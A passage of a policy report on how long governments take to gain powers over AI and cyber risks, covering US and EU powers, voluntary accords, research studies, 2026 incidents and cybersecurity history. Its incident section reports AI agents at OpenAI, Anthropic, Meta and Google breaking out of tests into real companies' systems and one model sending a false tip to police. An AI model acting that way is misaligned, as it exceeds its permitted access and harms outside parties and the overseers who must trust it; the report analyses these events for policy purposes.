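The United States had a power to demand information before the EU did, but lost it. Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, to make companies report on the training and safety tests of their most powerful models. The White House said in late January 2024 that it had begun to compel these reports, which puts the legal-powers lag at three months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required regular reports,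 but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

By the definition used here, the American lag lasted three months. By early December 2026, the duty to report had been gone for more than 22 months. Because the power rested on an existing law and a president's signature, it could be created and removed equally quickly. An act of Congress would have taken longer to pass and to repeal.

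Agencies can also use general law. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research non-profit METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. In early October Stan expected it to issue formal demands within weeks. The investigation supports Dickinson's view that old laws can deal with new technologies. However, the commission's powers centre on harm to consumers and competition, and it would probably struggle to apply them to a model that only its developer's staff can use.

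Several bills in Congress would create new powers. The House bill of June 2026 would write the government's testing centre into law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI systems. It would prohibit companies from deploying a system without taking part in the evaluations, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

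Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At that maximum rate, a violation lasting a year would cost about $91 million. The EU could fine a company with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million.

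On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Outside evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

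The biggest difference between these proposals is who has to act first. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would stop a company from releasing its model if it doesn't cooperate, while Anthropic's draft would let the company release it unless officials persuade a judge to block it. Requiring a judge's approval would help protect companies from a White House that wanted to punish one it disliked. But proving that a catastrophe is imminent requires strong evidence, which officials may not have if they can't test the model first. A gradual loss of control might not look imminent until it was too late. The EU's arrangement falls between the two, because the Commission can act on a likely breach and the company can challenge the decision in court afterwards.

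Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The American powers in the table below are therefore likely to stay as they are for some time. The table covers only powers over general-purpose models, not general laws on matters such as consumer protection and personal data.

| Jurisdiction | Demand information | Test a model | Fine | Stop a release |
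|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2026 | August 2026 | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| United States, federal | January 2024 to January 2025 | None | None | None |
| California | January 2026, through compulsory reports | None | January 2026 | None |
| New York | January 2027, through compulsory reports | None | January 2027 | None |
| South Korea | January 2026 | Inspection of offices and records only | January 2026 in law, but suspended for at least a year | January 2026, for violations |
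| China | August 2023 | August 2023, mainly for content | August 2023, under other laws | August 2023 |
| Britain | None | None | None | None |

### What voluntary agreements supply

Governments without legal powers have relied on companies' promises. Seven companies made commitments to the White House in July 2023, and 16 promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety plans and not to deploy models whose risks they couldn't reduce enough. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it early access to major models, two years before the EU could demand the same.

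The newest promise is the accord that Trump signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 with Elon Musk and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor and create a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Stan notes that the one-page document has no penalties or timeline, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign.

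The accord gives the government none of the four powers. The auditor examines the company's controls but reports to the company's own board. Officials have no right to see the reports, run their own tests, impose a fine or hold back a model. Trump then created his Super Intelligence Force, which can't compel anyone either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

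Still, promises are useful because companies can start keeping them at once, while a law takes years. They can cover subjects that legislators don't yet understand well enough to regulate, and legislators can learn from them which duties are practical before making them compulsory. An outside auditor may also find problems that a company's staff missed or preferred to ignore. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a company's broken public promise as deceptive.

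The main weakness of voluntary commitments is that they bind only the companies that sign, and only for as long as those companies want to be bound. A careless developer has the most to gain from staying out. A promise made during a public scandal may also weaken as attention moves elsewhere, just as earthquake insurance sales fall when memories of a quake fade.

The EU combines voluntary commitments with legal powers. If a company offers commitments during an investigation, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Companies that signed the code of practice can expect fewer requests for information than those that didn't, such as Meta. Christoph warns that this approach would fail if negotiations with companies produced only vague assurances. But the Commission's power to impose fines changes how companies negotiate.

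### Where American documents fall short

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, by Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), looks more broadly at how far governments turn concern into rules. It examines 684 federal documents on AI, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency papers, that had major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rated how thoroughly each document covered 24 kinds of AI risk and 14 sectors of the economy. A document earned the top score for a risk only if it described specific measures with clear procedures.

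Hung and colleagues compared this coverage with a survey of 272 experts, who rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5 over three anonymous rounds. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on the risk that also mentioned the sector. The experts rated finance 5 for fraud and scams, which converts to 1, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mentioned finance, so the gap is 0.8. For each sector, they squared its 24 gaps, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. They repeated the calculation with a measure that also accounted for how much detail the documents gave.

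In the version that included detail, finance and health care had the largest gaps. Experts rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, yet for every broad type of risk, fewer than 30% of the documents mentioned finance. Public administration and national security received much more attention.

The figures on individual risks are more useful for measuring lags:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with specific measures |
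|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Interactions between multiple AI agents | 9 | 1 |

For each risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it contained specific measures. Hung and colleagues suggest that some of this may be "symbolic governance", in which officials acknowledge a risk without setting enforceable terms. That is close to the lag studied here, but a short mention isn't always a failure, because some documents are deliberately flexible and others only need to refer to a risk in passing.

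In the study's three examples, a section of an anti-trafficking law took 435 days to go from proposal to enactment, a law on AI training for government buyers took 445, and a section on weather research fellowships took 664. Hung and colleagues point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

Three cases are too few to show how long Congress usually takes, and Hung and colleagues present them only as examples. None of them regulates AI companies. They also include only proposals that became law, which makes the wait look shorter than it is, since most bills never pass. The measured time also doesn't start when the government names a risk or end when officials can use a power.

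The coverage figures have limits too. The collection leaves out most general laws that don't mention AI, and finance and health care already have many of those, so a sector with a large gap may still be well regulated. The figures give equal weight to major executive orders and minor bills, and to proposals and enacted laws. The ratings also depend on an AI model. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project that classified the documents, chose that model after comparing several with human reviewers on only six documents.

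## What the incidents of 2026 showed about government readiness

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Over the next three months Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents with its own models, and in November an attack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to take services offline. Incidents test whether anyone notices a problem and whether anyone has the authority to deal with it, which budgets and statutes can't do.

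| Incident | Who brought it to light | Time to public disclosure | Public bodies that responded | Their authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days for the intrusion, 10 for OpenAI's role | US Federal Trade Commission, EU AI Office | Consumer protection law; the AI Act, from August |
| Four break-ins by Anthropic's models | Anthropic | Disclosures spread over six weeks | The same two | The same |
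| False tip to Philadelphia police, July | Anthropic | About two months | Philadelphia police | None over the model's developer |
| Attack on the DWP, November | The DWP | 1 day for the incident, 4 for the suspected use of AI | The DWP, with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Control of its own systems |

### The Hugging Face intrusion

An internal team at OpenAI saw early signs in late May, when it noticed an agent, a model that works through a multi-step task by itself, reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company opened a security incident on 5 July after an outage. The leaders handling it didn't know the significance of what the team had seen, and the tests resumed.

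Agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. They ran code on dozens of machines, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material to a public location. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. The company published a notice on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, as Willison (2026) recounts. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. Its staff connected the alert to the intrusion the next day, and OpenAI went public on 21 July.

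OpenAI made a public statement ten days after the intrusion and about eight weeks after the first sign of trouble. Fuller accounts came later. Fortune (2026) reported a 23-page account from Hugging Face in late July, and OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, alongside an independent report from the research non-profits METR and Redwood Research.

In its July notice and updates, OpenAI (2026) listed METR, Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike as outside helpers. It mentioned no public body, though officials may have been involved privately. The timing was also bad for regulators, because the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models did not begin until 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the 60 days that Trump gave American agencies in June to work on the secure deployment of frontier models had not yet passed.

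Two days after OpenAI's statement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the draft was dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything. The sponsors had a proposal ready when an event drew attention to the problem, as Kingdon would expect of people who use a policy window well.

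However, the bill might not have required OpenAI to report this incident. It requires developers to report events such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's models were in a structured test when they broke out. An official could argue that the test ended once the models reached another company's servers, but a developer could dispute that under the bill's wording.

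### Anthropic's disclosures

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

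On 9 October, Anthropic reported further cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). In July, one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (October 2026).

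The police could not easily tell that a model had written the tip. Anthropic had the records and decided when to search them and what to publish. It then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a precaution that no American law on AI would have let an official order.

Companies can warn governments early when they choose to, as Anthropic and OpenAI did before announcing in December that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. But a police force that receives a false tip has to wait for the developer to find the error and decide to report it.

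### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits in Britain, took several online services down on Thursday 26 November. It told the public the next morning in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026). On Saturday it confirmed a deliberate attack, according to AsiaOne's *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (2026).

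Evidence about AI's role has been slower to appear. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the attack was AI-enabled, while his office said only that its speed and nature "suggested" so. The government hasn't named a suspect or the agency that reached this judgement. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, declined to promise full disclosure because details might help future attackers, according to KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026), which relays reports from The Register. His concern is reasonable, but without those details outsiders can't judge whether this was an AI incident or an ordinary attack that moved unusually fast.

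Payments continued, but self-employed people who receive Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, couldn't report their monthly earnings online. They went to a jobcentre or gave the figures to a case manager by phone, and the department moved 1,400 staff to answering calls. The online service was working again by 7 December, 11 days after the attack, according to UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a written answer in which a minister credited "well-rehearsed plans".

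The department needed no new law to respond, because it was switching off its own computers. It also had help from the National Cyber Security Centre and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which both existed before the attack. Canada's foreign ministry, in a similar position that week, detected unauthorised activity on 25 November, took its export and import permit system offline, and restored it on 28 November. Canada also published no evidence for its statement that the attackers "appear" to have used AI tools.

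The government had not prevented the attack, although ministers had published a plan for its own cybersecurity more than ten months earlier, on 6 January. The statement introducing the plan, UK Parliament's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), cited an attack on the NHS pathology provider Synnovis that delayed more than 11,000 appointments and contributed to a patient's death. Martin's *British government takes services offline following 'cyber incident'* (2026) reported that the government had called the risk to the public sector "critically high" and admitted that it couldn't meet its target of securing every department against known weaknesses by 2030.

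Nine days before the attack, *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reported that MPs and a House of Lords committee had criticised Britain's cyber preparations. The opposition later pointed out that the Department for Work and Pensions' annual report had listed cybersecurity as a high risk.

Ten months is too short to replace old computer systems across a government, so the attack doesn't prove the plan was failing. It is also weak evidence about the government's capacity against AI in particular. Burnham said November had brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times. But the National Cyber Security Centre stressed that such attacks weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness. Ordinary security work would probably have helped the department more than a larger institute for testing models.

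McFadden announced three reviews and a planned amendment on whether government services should fall under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would impose duties on operators of important services. Birkland's theory predicts such speed after a visible harm. The reviews don't end any lag, because they add no staff, money or powers until somebody acts on them.

### Where public capacity worked

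AISI found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which gave both companies a chance to fix them. It had also measured how dangerous such models could be, and OpenAI's July notice cited its finding that models like GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long and complex cyber operations. British testers also reported an Anthropic model incident that wasn't among the company's four.

None of this work could have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part in it, but the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and pre-deployment testing doesn't cover such models. OpenAI was also running its tests with reduced safeguards to see the models' full abilities, so any safeguards that AISI had helped strengthen were partly switched off.

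Successes are harder to see than failures. When AISI finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, there is no incident for newspapers to report, and nobody can tell how many attacks the fix prevented.

### Planning from a scenario

Most governments prepare for risks by ranking their likelihood and impact. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works badly for AI, because experts disagree enormously about what is likely. Britain's internal risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. The paper proposes starting with a scenario and asking who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need. Defence and emergency planners have used similar methods since the early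 2000s.

The method has four steps:

1. Planners collect varied scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no features. The ones for cyberattacks are whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the technology, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three features give eight combinations, and the planners look for a severe scenario to fit each one.
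2. They list what a government might need to do, pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. Mengesha and colleagues list 65 of these capabilities.
3. They ask three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario: whether it meets a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
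4. They choose a rule for setting priorities. A cautious government might prefer capabilities that help in many scenarios without severe side effects, while another might pay only for those that could change the outcome of a crisis.

Setting the features in advance makes it harder for planners to fill the list with whatever worries them most. Of the 15 scenarios the United States once used to plan for national emergencies, 12 involved terrorism.

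The Hugging Face intrusion was an unintended harm caused by a model that one company held and that acted without human approval. The method dates each government response from the earliest moment when the response was needed, the government would have known to act, and the response could have reached its target. The need arose in late May. Without a duty on OpenAI to report, officials would probably have known nothing until Hugging Face's notice of 16 July, which came after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion. The agents remained active inside OpenAI's own network for another three days.

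| Capability | Who supplied it in July | Could a government have improvised it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the intrusion | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | No, without access to company records |
| Identify the model | OpenAI | No |
| Shut the model down | OpenAI | Only by persuading the company |
| Warn others affected | OpenAI | Yes, through existing cyber agencies |

Companies supplied everything in the table, so the response didn't depend on the government. If the developer had intended the harm or wanted to hide it, a government would have needed the first three capabilities and could not have reliably improvised any of them. It is also unclear which American agency would have been in charge, since CAISI tests models, CISA defends networks and the Federal Trade Commission polices companies. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, which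 costs very little.

In one trial, the gap between what scenarios needed and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. The attack on the DWP fits the low figure for cyberattacks, because existing agencies and rehearsed plans absorbed much of the shock. The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify because its effects were those of a cyberattack but its cause was closer to a loss of control. A government that classified it as a cyberattack might underestimate what it needed to prepare.

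The percentages are only illustrations. The team did the rating itself and had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another. The ratings assume a generally competent government, so they can't show whether any real country is ready.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government with only some of them may in effect have nothing. This claim seems too strong where companies cooperate, as OpenAI eventually did.

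### Which failures enter the record

Incident counts are hard to compare across governments because a government's capacity also affects which failures become public. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) takes this idea from imperial China, where ministers who controlled the paperwork could decide what the emperor learned. Niu argues that a highly digitised administration can similarly absorb its failures before anyone outside notices them.

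To test this, Niu used data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome was whether the AI Incident Database, which collects cases from the press and other public sources, recorded any incident in a country that year. The main explanatory measure was the country's score the previous year on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates how well governments provide services online on a scale from 0 to 1. Niu compared each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries, and allowed for a steady trend across the years.

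| Outcome | Coefficient on the index | Standard error | Country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident recorded, linear model | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80 |
| Any incident recorded, logit model | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48 |
| Incidents per million people, logged | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80 |

In the linear model, a country whose score rose by 0.1 was about 10 percentage points less likely to have an incident on record the following year. The logit model, which suits yes-or-no outcomes better, implies that the same rise nearly halved the odds. The rate of incidents hardly changed. Niu interprets this to mean that digitisation makes a failure less likely to become public at all, but does not make visible failures less frequent.

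This is thin evidence. The linear result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the true effect could plausibly be zero or twice the estimate. The logit result is significant at the usual 5% level but comes from just six countries, because the model drops countries where the outcome never changed. With so few countries, the usual standard errors tend to be too small.

Niu describes the third test as covering only years with a recorded incident, but it has as many observations as the full sample, so it probably includes years with none. A steady trend would miss a sudden jump in incidents, such as one after ChatGPT's release. The index measures online public services in general, which may have little to do with a government's ability to test AI.

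Niu accepts that a country's record may be empty because officials prevent failures or because they hide them, and that the figures can't show which. The best support for concealment comes from individual cases. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, who then had to disprove the debts. In the Netherlands, officials pursued families over childcare benefits under rigid rules with few ways to appeal. Both countries scored very highly for digital government, and in both the harm built up for a long time before it became a national scandal.

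Better capacity can also make a country's public record look worse. Suppose one country, Besk, has 100 AI failures a year and records 10 of them. Another, Arlund, has capable testers and a law that makes companies report failures, which cut its failures to 50 but lead it to record 20 of them. Arlund's public record then shows twice as many failures as Besk's, although Arlund had half as many.

The public record of the 2026 incidents has this bias too. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's models comes from the company's decision to search its own logs, and a careless developer that never searched would have had nothing to report. The DWP attack was impossible to hide because people lost access to their benefit accounts.

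### How far a few incidents can take the argument

One incident is enough to prove that a gap exists. The false tip showed that a model can mislead a public agency for two months, and the Hugging Face intrusion showed that a dangerous model can fall outside pre-deployment testing.

A few incidents can't establish how common such gaps are. Even if companies had been first to detect all of eight unrelated intrusions, public bodies might still be first in as many as 31% of such cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. The real cases are related, since several involved similar tests at the same few companies within a few months. Other intrusions may have gone unnoticed, and those would be the hardest tests of government readiness.

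The incidents also can't show that government powers would have helped. The EU could not demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic until after the July intrusion, so there is no government that had such powers at the time to compare with those that didn't. An incident at a developer the AI Office already supervises would be a better test, particularly if officials learned of it before the public did.

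## Cybersecurity: a history of naming and building

Most lags between naming an AI risk and building capacity against it began too recently for anyone to see how they will end. Cybersecurity has a longer record. Governments have been naming cyberattacks as a risk since the 1980s, and over the decades they have built capacity and sometimes lost it. In a rare early start, they began replacing today's encryption well before anyone could break it. They were still far from finished in December 2026, when two AI companies disclosed that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in today's encryption.

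### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the internet, which then connected mostly universities, research centres and military sites. It infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, according to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989). University experts removed it from most sites within two days. The worm wasted time and computing power but did no permanent damage, although GAO thought a few changes could have made it far more destructive. GAO told Congress in July 1989 that the lack of a central contact for security was one reason the worm had spread (*November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks*, 1989).

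Two managers at DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had funded much of the internet's development, helped pass on fixes. Within days they sent the agency's head a confidential memo recommending a round-the-clock response team, according to Communications of the ACM. On 14 November DARPA's deputy director ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and they agreed to put the team there, according to Claims Journal (2015). DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 6 December, and the team received its first emergency call that night. One surviving copy of the press release is dated 13 December, but the hacker magazine Phrack reprinted it with its official number and the earlier date.

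The whole process took 34 days. DARPA needed few approvals, because two officials could make the decision and the host institute already worked for the Pentagon. Birkland's theory of focusing events explains the speed just as well, because the harm was recent.

In its release, DARPA said that the country's growing reliance on networks had created new kinds of vulnerability. It named the risk and opened a body to address it on the same day, so the founding lag is zero. The lag is 51 months if counted from September 1984, when President Reagan signed a directive warning that government computer and telecommunications systems were highly susceptible to unauthorised access. A lag of zero is fairer to DARPA, since Reagan's directive was mainly about foreign spies and the National Security Agency (NSA) already had a computer security centre working on that.

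CERT could advise the owners of insecure computers but couldn't order them to do anything. Prosecutors could charge attackers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and won a conviction against Morris in January 1990.

Having a response team didn't solve the coordination problem. In May 2000, when CERT was more than 11 years old, the ILOVEYOU virus spread around the world by email. Later that month, a GAO director told a Senate subcommittee that the government still needed better ways to issue alerts and coordinate its response (Brock 2000, in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*).

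### Thirty years without an American reporting rule

On 15 July 1996, President Clinton named a broader risk in Executive Order 13010, which warned of computer-based attacks on the systems behind services such as electricity, telephones and banking. The order also created a commission to study the threat. The commissioners reported in October 1997 that they saw no imminent disaster but wanted the country to prepare while it had time. Clinton adopted much of their advice in Presidential Decision Directive 63, signed on 22 May 1998, which gave the government five years to develop the ability to protect critical infrastructure from deliberate attack.

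The FBI had opened a National Infrastructure Protection Center that February, 19 months after the executive order. GAO found in 2001 that most of the centre's warnings concerned attacks already under way. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, Congress moved most of the centre into the new Department of Homeland Security. The department created a National Cyber Security Division on 6 June 2003, two weeks after Clinton's deadline. In November 2018 Congress turned a larger part of the department into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

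The founding lag is 83 months measured to the division and 268 months measured to CISA. Neither figure is very informative, because each new body took over people who already worked on the problem. The true founding lag is the one measured to the FBI's centre, even though the centre did the job poorly.

Legal powers came one industry at a time. Banks and hospitals had rules for protecting customers' records by the early 2000s. In January 2008, 138 months after Clinton's order, federal energy regulators approved compulsory security standards for the electricity grid. Pipelines had only voluntary guidelines until criminals forced the Colonial Pipeline to close in May 2021, causing fuel shortages across the south-eastern states. Three weeks later the Transportation Security Administration used its existing emergency powers to make pipeline companies report attacks. It then issued detailed technical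 orders. Companies criticised these as unworkable, and the agency rewrote them a year later.

In March 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act to create a reporting duty for every critical industry. Companies will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only after CISA issues a rule that settles who must report and what counts as serious. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final version. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that many commenters asked for a narrower rule that fitted better with other agencies' requirements. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributed part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland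 Security.

The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and Mascellino reported that it was still there on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The pipeline order took three weeks because one agency could issue it alone. The general rule has needed an act of Congress, a proposal, public comments, a redraft and a White House review, one after another. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed this kind of sequence for delay.

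### Capacity lost

CISA had about 3,400 staff in January 2025 and about 2,400 a year later, after the Trump administration encouraged resignations and cut programmes. In September 2026 the agency was preparing to hire roughly 250 people to rebuild its core teams (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). That would replace about a quarter of those who left, and new recruits take time to learn the work.

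The administration also dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025. The board investigated major cyberattacks, and at the time it was examining how Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies.

Laws can lapse too. A 2015 act protects companies from lawsuits when they share threat information with each other and the government. Congress set it to expire after ten years, and it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 until a short extension revived it. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that in November 2026 associations of infrastructure operators pressed for another ten years, citing AI threats as the reason for urgency.

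The founding lag doesn't measure any of this, and GAO's audits are a better guide to the years after a body opens. GAO put federal information security on its High Risk List in 1997, and the area has stayed there and grown to include critical infrastructure and privacy. As of June 2024, GAO counted 1,610 cybersecurity recommendations it had made in public reports since 2010. Agencies had carried out about 65% of them, leaving 567 outstanding. That percentage doesn't show how close the government was to being secure, because it counts small fixes and major reforms equally and attackers' methods improved over the same years.

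### Britain

In its National Security Strategy of 18 October 2010, the British government put hostile cyberattacks and large-scale cybercrime in the top tier of national risks, alongside terrorism. The next day's defence review set aside £650 million over four years for cybersecurity. Spending began the following April, so the funding lag was less than six months. Cybersecurity received new money in a year when most departments were losing it, probably because ministers settled the strategy and the spending together.

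More than half of the money went to the intelligence agencies, which already had the experts. Businesses found it hard to know whom to ask for help. In a 2015 speech the chancellor, George Osborne, complained of an "alphabet soup" of responsible bodies and promised a single one. The National Cyber Security Centre opened on 3 October 2016 as part of GCHQ, one of the intelligence agencies. It combined several existing teams, including a national response team that had opened in 2014. The 72 months between the strategy and the centre's opening were mostly the time Britain took to reorganise people it already employed.

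Britain first gained legal powers over cybersecurity across several vital industries on 10 May 2018, when the Network and Information Systems Regulations took effect. Operators in energy, transport, health, water and digital infrastructure had to secure their systems and report serious incidents or face fines of up to £17 million. Telecoms companies had been under similar duties since 2011. Both sets of duties came from European law, and Britain might have acted later without an outside deadline.

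The government reviewed the regulations twice and decided to extend them, according to Conventus Law's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. It announced the bill in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024 and published its plans the following April, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to Parliament* records. The bill reached the Commons on 12 November 2025. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to take the bill up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would require data centres and the firms that run other companies' computer systems to send a first report within 24 hours of discovering an incident and a fuller one within 72.

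The same King's Speech promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but ministers have never published that bill. The cyber bill was easier to start because officials were amending regulations that had been in force for six years and knew where they fell short. Even so, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the bill had been in development for more than five years when a Lords committee criticised it in November. The committee thought the bill's scope too limited, and the bill leaves out most of the public sector.

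On 19 October the UK government proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would still have to consult industry and make further regulations before the amendment changed what companies had to do.

Britain named cyberattacks a top-level risk in 2010 and funded work against them at once, but the National Audit Office has twice found that security improved more slowly than ministers hoped. In 2019 it reported that officials had high confidence in their evidence for only one of the 12 goals of a later cybersecurity programme. In January 2025 it reported that reviewers had found significant gaps in the defences of 58 critical government systems, and that a third of government cybersecurity jobs were vacant or filled by temporary staff.

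### Estonia

In late April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots followed, and for about three weeks floods of junk traffic disrupted the websites of ministries, newspapers and banks. On 1 May the foreign minister, Urmas Paet, said the attacks came from Russian government computers, though Estonia never proved that Russia had directed them.

Estonia had opened a national response team the year before. Its few staff worked with banks, internet providers and contacts abroad to block the traffic. In May 2008 the government adopted a cybersecurity strategy, and seven NATO members agreed to set up a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, which Estonia had proposed in 2004 when it joined the alliance. The attack turned an existing proposal into a priority, as Kingdon's theory would predict. In July 2009 a new Emergency Act required providers of vital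 services to protect their computer systems, and in 2011 Estonia gave the work to a dedicated agency, the Information System Authority.

Estonia acted faster than the United States or Britain, but it had advantages. It has about 1.3 million people and a small government, and its citizens already banked online, so the importance of the attacks was obvious. The attackers also used crude methods that did little lasting damage. Estonia's domestic legal powers did not help it pursue people abroad. Russia declined to assist the investigation, and Estonian courts fined one student.

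| Starting document | First public body | Founding lag | First security duties across several vital industries | Legal-powers lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Executive Order 13010, July 1996 | FBI infrastructure centre, February 1998 | 19 months | Reporting rule still under review | At least 364 months |
| Britain, Cyber Security Strategy, June 2009 | GCHQ operations centre, 2009–10 | Less than a year | Regulations, May 2018 | 107 months |
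| Britain, National Security Strategy, October 2010 | National Cyber Security Centre, October 2016 | 72 months | Regulations, May 2018 | 91 months |
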